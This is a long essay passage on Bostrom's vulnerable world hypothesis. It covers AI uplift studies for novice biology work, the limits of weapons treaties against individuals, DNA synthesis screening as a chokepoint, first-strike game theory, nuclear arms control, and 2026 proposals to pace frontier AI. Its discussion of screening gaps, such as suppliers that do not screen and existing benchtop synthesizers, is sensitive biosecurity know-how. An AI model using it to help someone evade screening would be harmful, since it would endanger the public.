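Such a discovery seems most likely in biotechnology. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it the only existing source of weapons that terrorists could plausibly make themselves and that might threaten humanity's survival, because a contagious organism copies and spreads itself. They think traditional microbiology is unlikely to produce a pathogen that could overcome both natural barriers and the medical response. Genetic engineering might, and it requires less skill every year. By 2017 a laboratory at the University of Alberta had synthesized horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox. Experts disagree about how far this trend will go, and Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the chance of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term.

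AI could change that estimate if it replaced the training and colleagues that a would-be attacker lacks. In an update to his essay, Kelly grants that this may become possible but expects society to use the same AI to identify and stop such people. Researchers have since begun to measure whether AI can replace training and colleagues in this way.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone, with no instructions beyond a goal, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with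 AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The result does not rule out a benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

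For the vulnerable world hypothesis, the low completion rate in both groups matters as much as the gap between them. If 5 per cent of 8,000 willing people could master a dangerous technique, that would still be 400 people. But the true fraction should be much smaller, because a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the organizers supplied, work without their simplifications and join the steps into one project, which they never asked anyone to do.

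The models in the trial are also long out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, cites a later experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The review suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, Bostrom's "semi-skilled" group deserves the most attention.

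Developers' own assessments have become less reassuring. The AI company Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the public evidence for that verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive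 tests with human participants.

Known weapons can kill many people, but if Kallenborn and Ackerman are right about traditional pathogens, a biological black ball would probably have to be new. The higher threshold is therefore more relevant here, but it is also the one with the least evidence. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, another AI developer, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the result was not statistically significant, one participant was a large outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial was too small to show that the help was negligible.

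### A friendly world, and whether anyone could tell

Nielsen places his Friendly World Hypothesis, under which no black ball is at all likely to appear, at the opposite end of a continuum from Bostrom's hypothesis. A world in which a new technology brings a 20 per cent chance of devastation over a century, for instance, would fall between them. The evidence about individuals fits this middle ground better than either extreme, since few people want mass destruction, even fewer are able to cause it, and nobody can show that the two groups will stay separate.

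One argument for a friendly world is that if there were a trivially easy way to destroy everything, someone or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen thinks this argument works reasonably well for accidents but badly for deliberate searches. Water molecules, for example, can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water deeply could go straight to a dangerous arrangement, if there is one. New weapons usually come from that kind of understanding, so the absence of accidents is weak evidence about what a deliberate search might find.

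Nielsen imagines a planet to show how a vulnerable world could look safe to its inhabitants. It has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and once their chemists understood this, anyone with a spark and a little oxygen could set the deserts alight. Until then, sensible people would find the idea absurd. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example needs only to be possible in principle.

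He doubts that the hypothesis is testable in the usual sense. No number of harmless inventions could refute it, because it says only that a black ball will turn up "at some point". A black ball could refute the friendly view, but perhaps too late for the knowledge to help anyone. Even a complete understanding of physics would not settle the question, because a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. A pathogen's effect depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes.

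Without a test, people rely on intuition, which Nielsen thinks depends a good deal on their training. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results, while an economist may never have. Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life and now doubts it.

Individual technologies are easier to test than the hypothesis as a whole. Researchers can measure how many novices complete a procedure, what it costs, and how many people it takes. Showing that one technology is hard to misuse reveals little about the next. Evidence of a technology that many people could easily misuse would count for much more, because a single black ball is enough to make the hypothesis true.

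## Why treaties between states cannot stop individuals

Suppose governments identified a technology that almost anyone could use to kill millions, and all of them sincerely wanted to ban it. They could sign a treaty, but it would bind only the governments, not the individuals it is meant to stop. Each government would then have to pass a law, and its police would have to enforce that law on everyone in the country.

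Treaties influence governments because governments have something to lose, such as trade, reputation or the other side's restraint. Criminal law influences most people for a similar reason. Neither has much influence on the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Nobody can negotiate with them as a group, because they have no leader who could sign for them. A government can stop them only by catching them in time or denying them something they need, so it can comply fully with a treaty and still fail to prevent an attack.

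### One failure among 193

Let *rᵢ* be the probability that state *i* stops every attempt on its territory over some period, say ten years. If the states succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 193 members of the United Nations succeed is

P(no attack gets through) = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₁₉₃

If each of 193 states is 99 per cent reliable, and their failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each state would have to be about 99.95 per cent reliable.

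The probability that every state succeeds can never be higher than the probability that the least reliable one does. If 192 states were certain to succeed and the last had an even chance of failing, the world would have only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and nothing the 192 did at home could improve that. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Another example is a sea wall, which protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch.

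The figure of 14 per cent assumes that states fail independently, which may not be true. If one trick defeats every police force, failures will tend to occur together, and the chance that all the states succeed could be anywhere from 14 to 99 per cent. The figure also ignores differences in population. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people, so if one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a hundred countries like Tuvalu would have about one such person between them. Treating Tuvalu as the equal of India exaggerates the danger if attackers stay at home, but they can travel, and a careful one would look for the country where the police are least likely to notice. This is why Bostrom says it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack the necessary controls.

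The calculation also assumes that one successful attack is enough to devastate civilization, as with Bostrom's pathogen. If that took hundreds of attacks, as with easy nukes, a treaty that worked in nine-tenths of the world might prevent most of them, and civilization might survive the rest.

### The two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons and obliges them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. It has no inspectors. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) acknowledges that people often call the convention weak for this reason, but credits it with a major part in an "underlying success", which is that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many had feared.

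*Voluntary Weapons Control* (Van der Kley, 2026) suggests that states have had little interest in seriously regulating the technologies that could produce biological weapons because such weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield. If that is right, the record of the Biological Weapons Convention mainly shows that governments will give up weapons they did not much want, and is weak evidence that they can restrain a person who does want them.

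Governments have spent decades trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. A new working group, set up in 2022, decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that by late August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of their final report. They had five working days left, in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". On verification, CBW Events describes a clear consensus that a conference in 2027 should set up another working group.

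Even a good verification system would mainly check whether governments were running weapons programmes, and five people in a rented house would not appear in any government's declaration. Controls on who can obtain materials and equipment would do more against such a group, but the treaty's members disagree about those too. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, published by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, some states put easier access for peaceful purposes first, while others insist on their right to refuse dangerous transfers.

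The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. Unlike the biological treaty, it has a permanent organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. They have been less consistent in applying the ban to private individuals. Every member must make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do, but by about 2020 only around three-fifths had reported laws that covered all the basic requirements.

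A law also needs a government that can enforce it. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW later concluded that the Islamic State used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier, but its government did not control the area and could not enforce the ban on the attackers.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Japan's treaties

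Syria's failure is unsurprising because it was in the middle of a civil war. But Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, spent years working on weapons in Japan, which in the 1990s was rich, peaceful and well policed. A reliability estimate of 99 per cent would have been as reasonable for Japan as for any other state.

Japan joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1982 and passed a law against biological weapons the same year. The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make and spread them anyway in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, the attempts made nobody ill, but only because its members did the work badly. The police learned of this programme after the subway attack.

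Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but did not ratify it until September 1995, and the treaty came into force in 1997. While Aum was making sarin, no Japanese law specifically prohibited producing or possessing it. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. By the end of the year they had chemical evidence of sarin near one of Aum's compounds, but they moved cautiously, partly because Aum had legal protection as a registered religious organization. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995. The cult learned of the plan and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, hoping to divert the police.

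Aum's attack is arguably not a test of the chemical convention, which was not yet in force. If it had been, Japan would have had a specific offence covering chemical weapons and controls on the relevant chemicals, and the police might have had grounds to search the compound months earlier. Japan passed such laws within weeks of the attack. Giving a competent police force an earlier reason to act seems to be the most a treaty can do against a group like Aum. International inspections would probably have added little, because they concentrate on plants that governments declare, and Aum would have been unlikely to tell the government about its own. The missing law was also not the only obstacle, since murder was already a crime and the police had not raided Aum in the nine months after the deaths in Matsumoto.

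The biological case is stronger evidence because both the treaty and the national law were in place, and neither stopped or revealed the attempt.

### Resolution 1540

The United Nations Security Council tried to close this gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every state to prohibit "non-state actors", meaning anyone not acting for a government, from making, acquiring, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard related materials and control their export. The Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members, so these duties apply even to states that have not joined the relevant treaties.

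Formally, the resolution goes beyond voluntary coordination and resembles a small piece of the global governance Bostrom describes. In practice, the Council left each state to decide which laws were appropriate. A committee collects national reports, records each country's measures in a table and arranges help for states that ask for it, but it cannot inspect laboratories or punish governments that do too little.

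By 2022, when the committee completed a comprehensive review, more than 180 of the 193 member states had submitted at least one report. In a November 2025 statement published by the United Nations, the committee's chair praised the "significant progress" states had made but said full and effective implementation was still a long-term task, 21 years after the resolution. In March 2026, the committee had no chair because Council members were still bargaining over who would lead which committee (Security Council Report, 2026). Preparations have begun for another review in 2027, and several Council members have again asked the committee to help states close gaps, according to a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

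These figures count reports and laws. Nobody measures whether the police in a given country could find five people working quietly in a rented house, so reliability could be well below 99 per cent in many states even with near-universal reporting.

### Why no terrorist has had a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence against this pessimism. They have existed since 1945, and Bostrom himself observes that no non-state actor is believed ever to have possessed one. Aum and al-Qaeda sought them, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. Aum had plenty of money and recruited trained scientists.

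The main obstacle to a terrorist group building a nuclear weapon has been getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either takes an industrial effort that is hard to hide, so the group would almost certainly have to buy or steal it. About 22 states hold a kilogram or more of such material, down from more than 50 in the early 1990s, as governments have removed it from research reactors and other poorly guarded sites.

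This changes the weakest-link calculation. If only 22 states have anything to guard and each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²², or about 80 per cent instead of 14. Guarding a known number of buildings is also much easier than watching a population. A failure would be terrible but limited, because material stolen for one bomb threatens one city.

An input like this is a chokepoint, meaning that every route to the weapon requires it, few people can supply it, and those suppliers can withhold it from dangerous customers without crippling ordinary life. Governments can then put the burden of the law on people whom the threat of prison deters, such as the manager of an enrichment plant, rather than on would-be bombers who may not care about prison. A chokepoint also makes treaties more practical, because only the states where the suppliers are have to agree.

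Good guarding is only part of the explanation. Police in Europe seized small quantities of stolen weapons-grade material several times in the 1990s, and nobody knows what they missed. Building a working bomb from stolen material would also take skills that most groups lack. But Aum's record suggests that access matters more than legal status. With the same leader and funds, the cult got nowhere with nuclear weapons, failed with biological ones, and killed people with a chemical one. It could obtain much of what it needed for biological weapons but lacked the competence to use it, so a more skilful group might have succeeded.

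### DNA synthesis as a possible chokepoint

Biology may have a partial equivalent. Laboratories often order specific DNA sequences online from companies that make them. These companies can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published sequence would normally need such a supplier or a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint".

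Many of the large gene synthesis companies already screen orders voluntarily as members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. An international technical standard has also existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it. The article sorts countries into those with formal screening policies, those that rely on guidance or patchy oversight, and those with nothing.

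Voluntary screening puts participating companies at a disadvantage because it costs money and delays orders, so firms that skip it can undercut them. It also works less well than the number of participants might suggest. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT sent 38 DNA suppliers test orders that screening should have flagged, and 36 shipped them. Some suppliers responded that the customer was a genuine research organization, which is a reasonable defence of their customer checks but a weaker one of their sequence checks.

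Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would get through 28 per cent of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would always get through. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also call for "strategic ambiguity", which means keeping outsiders unsure which companies are lax. This protection is fragile because it depends on nobody publishing or selling the information.

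Governments have begun to replace voluntary screening with rules, but at very different speeds. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three approaches, each of which had an example in 2026. Britain had voluntary guidance, the United States attached conditions to public funding, and the European Union had a proposal for binding law.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, covers everyone who sells or buys synthetic DNA in the country, including makers of benchtop machines. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes, ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, but in August 2026 ministers were considering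 a law to make these measures compulsory, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The United States went further on 5 November 2026 with a policy that will require scientists who receive federal money for life-sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, check all orders above a minimum length with software that a federal standards agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that the software has not cleared. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the penalties include losing federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against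 the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their staff buy.

All of these penalties work through federal money, so the policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. President Trump's order of May 2025, which called for the new rules, had also aimed to reach research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market. One of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Department of Commerce to write binding rules. Large American suppliers have endorsed legislation of this kind, presumably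 because it would also bind their cheaper competitors.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who thinks the American policy on synthetic DNA will make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover the many synthesizers already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter organisms in ways that do not begin with synthetic DNA. The second gap is more serious for anyone who hopes to use synthesis as a chokepoint, because governments could in time replace old machines, but screening rules cannot cover methods that bypass synthesis.

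The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 as part of a wider package on health and competitiveness (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal includes common duties to screen and report for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers. A Council of the EU document says these duties are needed because national screening rules differ or do not exist, which raises companies' costs and weakens prevention. Such a binding law would cover private buyers, whom the American policy leaves out, but only within the EU.

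No treaty covers DNA synthesis, and one may not be needed. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening around the world through commercial pressure. Hopkins estimates that American buyers account for about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and nearly all the firms that provide screening services are American. A foreign supplier that wants those buyers would have to meet American standards, whatever its own government's position. Unlike a treaty, this approach does not require persuading 193 governments, but it would not affect a supplier willing to sell only to buyers elsewhere.

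Synthetic DNA is harder to control than fissile material because its suppliers are private and more numerous, ordinary medicine and research depend on it, and the machines that make it are getting smaller. Screening would still stop some attackers, expose others, and make the rest need more skill. That added difficulty could matter a good deal, since Aum's biological programme failed for lack of skill. Policy changes could also close some of the gaps. Legislators can extend rules to private buyers, and cryptographic screening could ease companies' worries about revealing their customers' designs.

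### When there is nothing to guard

Whether an agreement between states can protect against individuals therefore depends largely on whether the technology has a chokepoint. If it does, governments can concentrate on a few suppliers, who have businesses to lose, and leave most people alone. The agreement needs to include only the states where those suppliers operate, and it can work even if many other governments are weak or indifferent.

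Chokepoints can also disappear. Laser isotope separation would weaken the chokepoint for nuclear weapons, and each improvement in benchtop synthesis makes DNA companies a little less necessary. Governments can slow this by deciding early how a technology may be sold, as the American rule on new synthesizers is meant to do. But they have to act before the machines are widespread, when the danger is still hypothetical and most customers are legitimate.

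Without a chokepoint, governments can only watch people. A treaty against easy nukes would oblige each of 193 states to monitor everyone who owned glass and a battery. The 14 per cent figure would apply to how well they did this.

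## When states gain by breaking an agreement

Even if every government could reliably stop its own citizens from misusing a dangerous technology, the governments themselves would still have it. Type-2a vulnerabilities would therefore remain, such as Bostrom's "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first survives more or less intact. Whether a promise can prevent war in such a world depends on whether states would attack out of fear or because they expect to gain.

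### Fear and temptation

Two hypothetical states each decide whether to hold back or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice. In the "assurance game", a state that strikes a passive rival ends up worse off than if it had held back, because of harms such as fallout and a ruined export market. In the "temptation game", it ends up better off.

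| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (both games) | 0 | −100 |
| Strike (assurance game) | −10 | −60 |
| Strike (temptation game) | +5 | −60 |

Let *q* be the probability a state assigns to its rival striking. In the assurance game, the expected payoff is −100*q* for holding back and −10(1 − *q*) − 60*q*, or −10 − 50*q*, for striking. Striking is better only if *q* is above 20 per cent, so an agreement to hold back is self-enforcing as long as each state thinks the other is less than 20 per cent likely to strike.

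Fear of an attack can make one more likely. A government might see a 10 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive and will attack regardless, and a 15 per cent chance that a rival that isn't aggressive will attack out of fear. The total chance of attack is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5 per cent, which is enough to start a war that probably neither side wanted.

Inspections can reverse this. Suppose a government thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of attack, and inspectors would detect preparations for one four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 6 per cent.

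Inspections would not help in the temptation game, because a government that believes its rival's promise to hold back still gains by striking. Striking has an expected payoff of 5 − 65*q* and holding back has one of −100*q*, so striking is better by 5 + 35*q* however likely the rival is to strike. Both states therefore strike and end up at −60, although both would have had 0 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

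Voluntary agreement can therefore solve an assurance problem, but it fails when a state gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. The payoffs then have to change. A penalty of more than 5 for striking would turn the temptation game into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 40 would make holding back the better choice even for a state that expected to be attacked.

In ordinary diplomacy, a state that breaks an agreement often loses future cooperation. The prospect of that loss can sustain a trade deal, or a limit on weapons that a state could exceed only gradually, because the other side has time to respond in kind. It does little to deter a first strike that would leave the victim unable to respond.

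Bostrom suggests that states might be tempted to attack if conquest became profitable again. This could happen if new manufacturing or energy technology made physical resources more valuable, or if population growth made farmland more valuable. Some scholars of international relations think that conquest has been less profitable since economies became post-industrial, and that this has helped to keep the peace. An attacker that had shown it was willing to use nuclear weapons might also gain the power to intimidate other countries.

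Real governments have to guess at each other's payoffs. A state with nothing to gain from war may still strike if it believes its rival is tempted to attack. Trust therefore requires each side to be right about both what the other wants and what it is doing.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan close to what Bertrand Russell had asked for in the House of Lords seven months earlier. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

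Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet government also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

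The dispute over the order of steps looks like a failure of assurance. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed with no means of checking whether anyone else was building a bomb. A more gradual exchange might have suited both. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and historians still disagree about whether he wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. If he did, no timetable would have helped. As Bostrom notes, most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favoured proposals for international control, but by then they had little say.

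### Peace through retaliation

A change in the weapons eventually made a first strike less attractive. If the victim keeps enough submarines to retaliate, an attacker who strikes first might lose 60 instead of 10. The attacker then gets −60 whatever the rival does, so in the assurance game striking makes sense only if the chance of being attacked exceeds 60 per cent, up from 20. The same change removes the temptation, since an expected gain of 5 becomes a loss of 60. No higher authority is needed to punish the attacker, because the victim's own forces can do it.

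This security was hard to achieve, and some ways of pursuing it could make matters worse. For a time the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, which was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack if there were enough of them, but that many missiles could also threaten the other side with a first strike. Truck-mounted missiles are harder to find, but the Soviet Union didn't add them until 1985. Even the submarines may have been less safe than people assumed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the navy at one time knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

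Arms control helped most where it protected the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which neither could gain by striking first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, because a country with good defences might hope to strike first and then block the weakened retaliation. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each.

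The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification, fared much worse. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. No inspectors could expose the programme, and other members had given up the weapons they would have needed to respond in kind. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

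Verified agreements have ended too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but nine states have them, and the United States and Russia still hold nearly nine-tenths.

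### Two readings of the nuclear record

Bostrom sees the superpowers' attempts at nuclear disarmament as a failure. Both accepted that they lived under threat of annihilation, and they could have greatly reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their weapons. After decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. If states could not solve "this most obvious collective action problem" without an authority to enforce a treaty, he sees little reason to expect them to solve a harder one.

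No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though there has been no world government. Bostrom treats the surviving arsenals as evidence that cooperation failed, while a believer in deterrence would say they kept the peace. Complete disarmament might even have been less stable, since a state that secretly kept ten bombs would have had enormous power over rivals with none. Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, scholars of international security, think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

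Others think the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that a nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not during the Cold War.

The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test does not show that the risk is low. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would still be about 46 per cent. At the same annual risk, the chance of getting through 300 years would be only 5 per cent.

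The nuclear record shows that peace between armed rivals does not always require a world authority. It is much weaker evidence that peace would hold if one side could safely strike first, because the victim could not retaliate. Better sensors, drones and AI may already be making nuclear forces easier to find, especially those of states with small arsenals. A technology that completed this process would return the superpowers to a threshold nearer 20 per cent than 60, and they would have to rely on trust and inspections when both were most frightened.

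### What global governance could mean

Several different arrangements might provide the global governance that Bostrom's argument requires. The mildest is a treaty with inspectors, which can be enough for an assurance game. A treaty with sanctions can also deter states that are tempted to break it, provided the sanctions outweigh the gain. They did not for North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons through nearly two decades of UN sanctions.

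A stronger body could control the dangerous materials itself, as the Baruch Plan proposed. Bostrom also imagines an institution that orders every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons. It would then either inspect as intrusively as necessary or keep its own arsenal, so that a state that secretly rebuilt a few bombs would gain nothing. States would have to agree to create such a body while they still had reasons to distrust one another, and they failed to do so in 1946.

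Bostrom thinks a single dominant superpower would suffice in theory. It could impose a penalty of any size without anyone's consent. Such a state might abuse its position, but dominance would also be difficult to achieve. A rival that sees another state approaching permanent dominance has a reason to attack before it is too late, so the attempt could cause the war that dominance was supposed to prevent. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not use that advantage to stop the Soviet nuclear programme.

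### Pacing the development of AI

Bostrom gives the race to build machine superintelligence as a possible real-world case of Type-2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies described much the same predicament in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

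In a letter, 1,134 AI staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so immediately (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

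Those endorsements could mean that the companies are in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. But they are weak evidence of this, because a company that intended to race ahead would also want its competitors to slow down. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and it later delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That delay is still short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

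Amodei considers the evaluators key to verifying any commitment and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist David Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Evaluators without legal powers could be enough if the companies need only assurance that the others will comply, but if each would profit by racing whatever the others did, Karpf is right that somebody must also be able to punish them.

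The government first chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two months later, Amodei asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a way to pace the most advanced models generally. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and would let the government block training or releases. Amodei wants a law because he thinks only a law can "ensure universal compliance" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

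David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, replied to Amodei in September that the leading companies could simply slow down and should stop pretending to need permission, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). Each company is free to slow down, but one that does so alone may only hand its lead to a less careful competitor, which is the problem the July letter described.

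In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to a badly drafted law, and a reason for legislators not to let the leading companies write the law. But it does not show that those companies could restrain themselves without a law. A law that applied only to the largest developers would avoid much of the burden Sacks describes, though it would also miss whatever dangers small models pose.

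An American law could change the incentives for American companies, but it would not bind China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would hold safety talks with China while keeping export controls, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. The controls could preserve an American lead and so make it easier to slow down. They could also convince the Chinese government that the United States is seeking dominance, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

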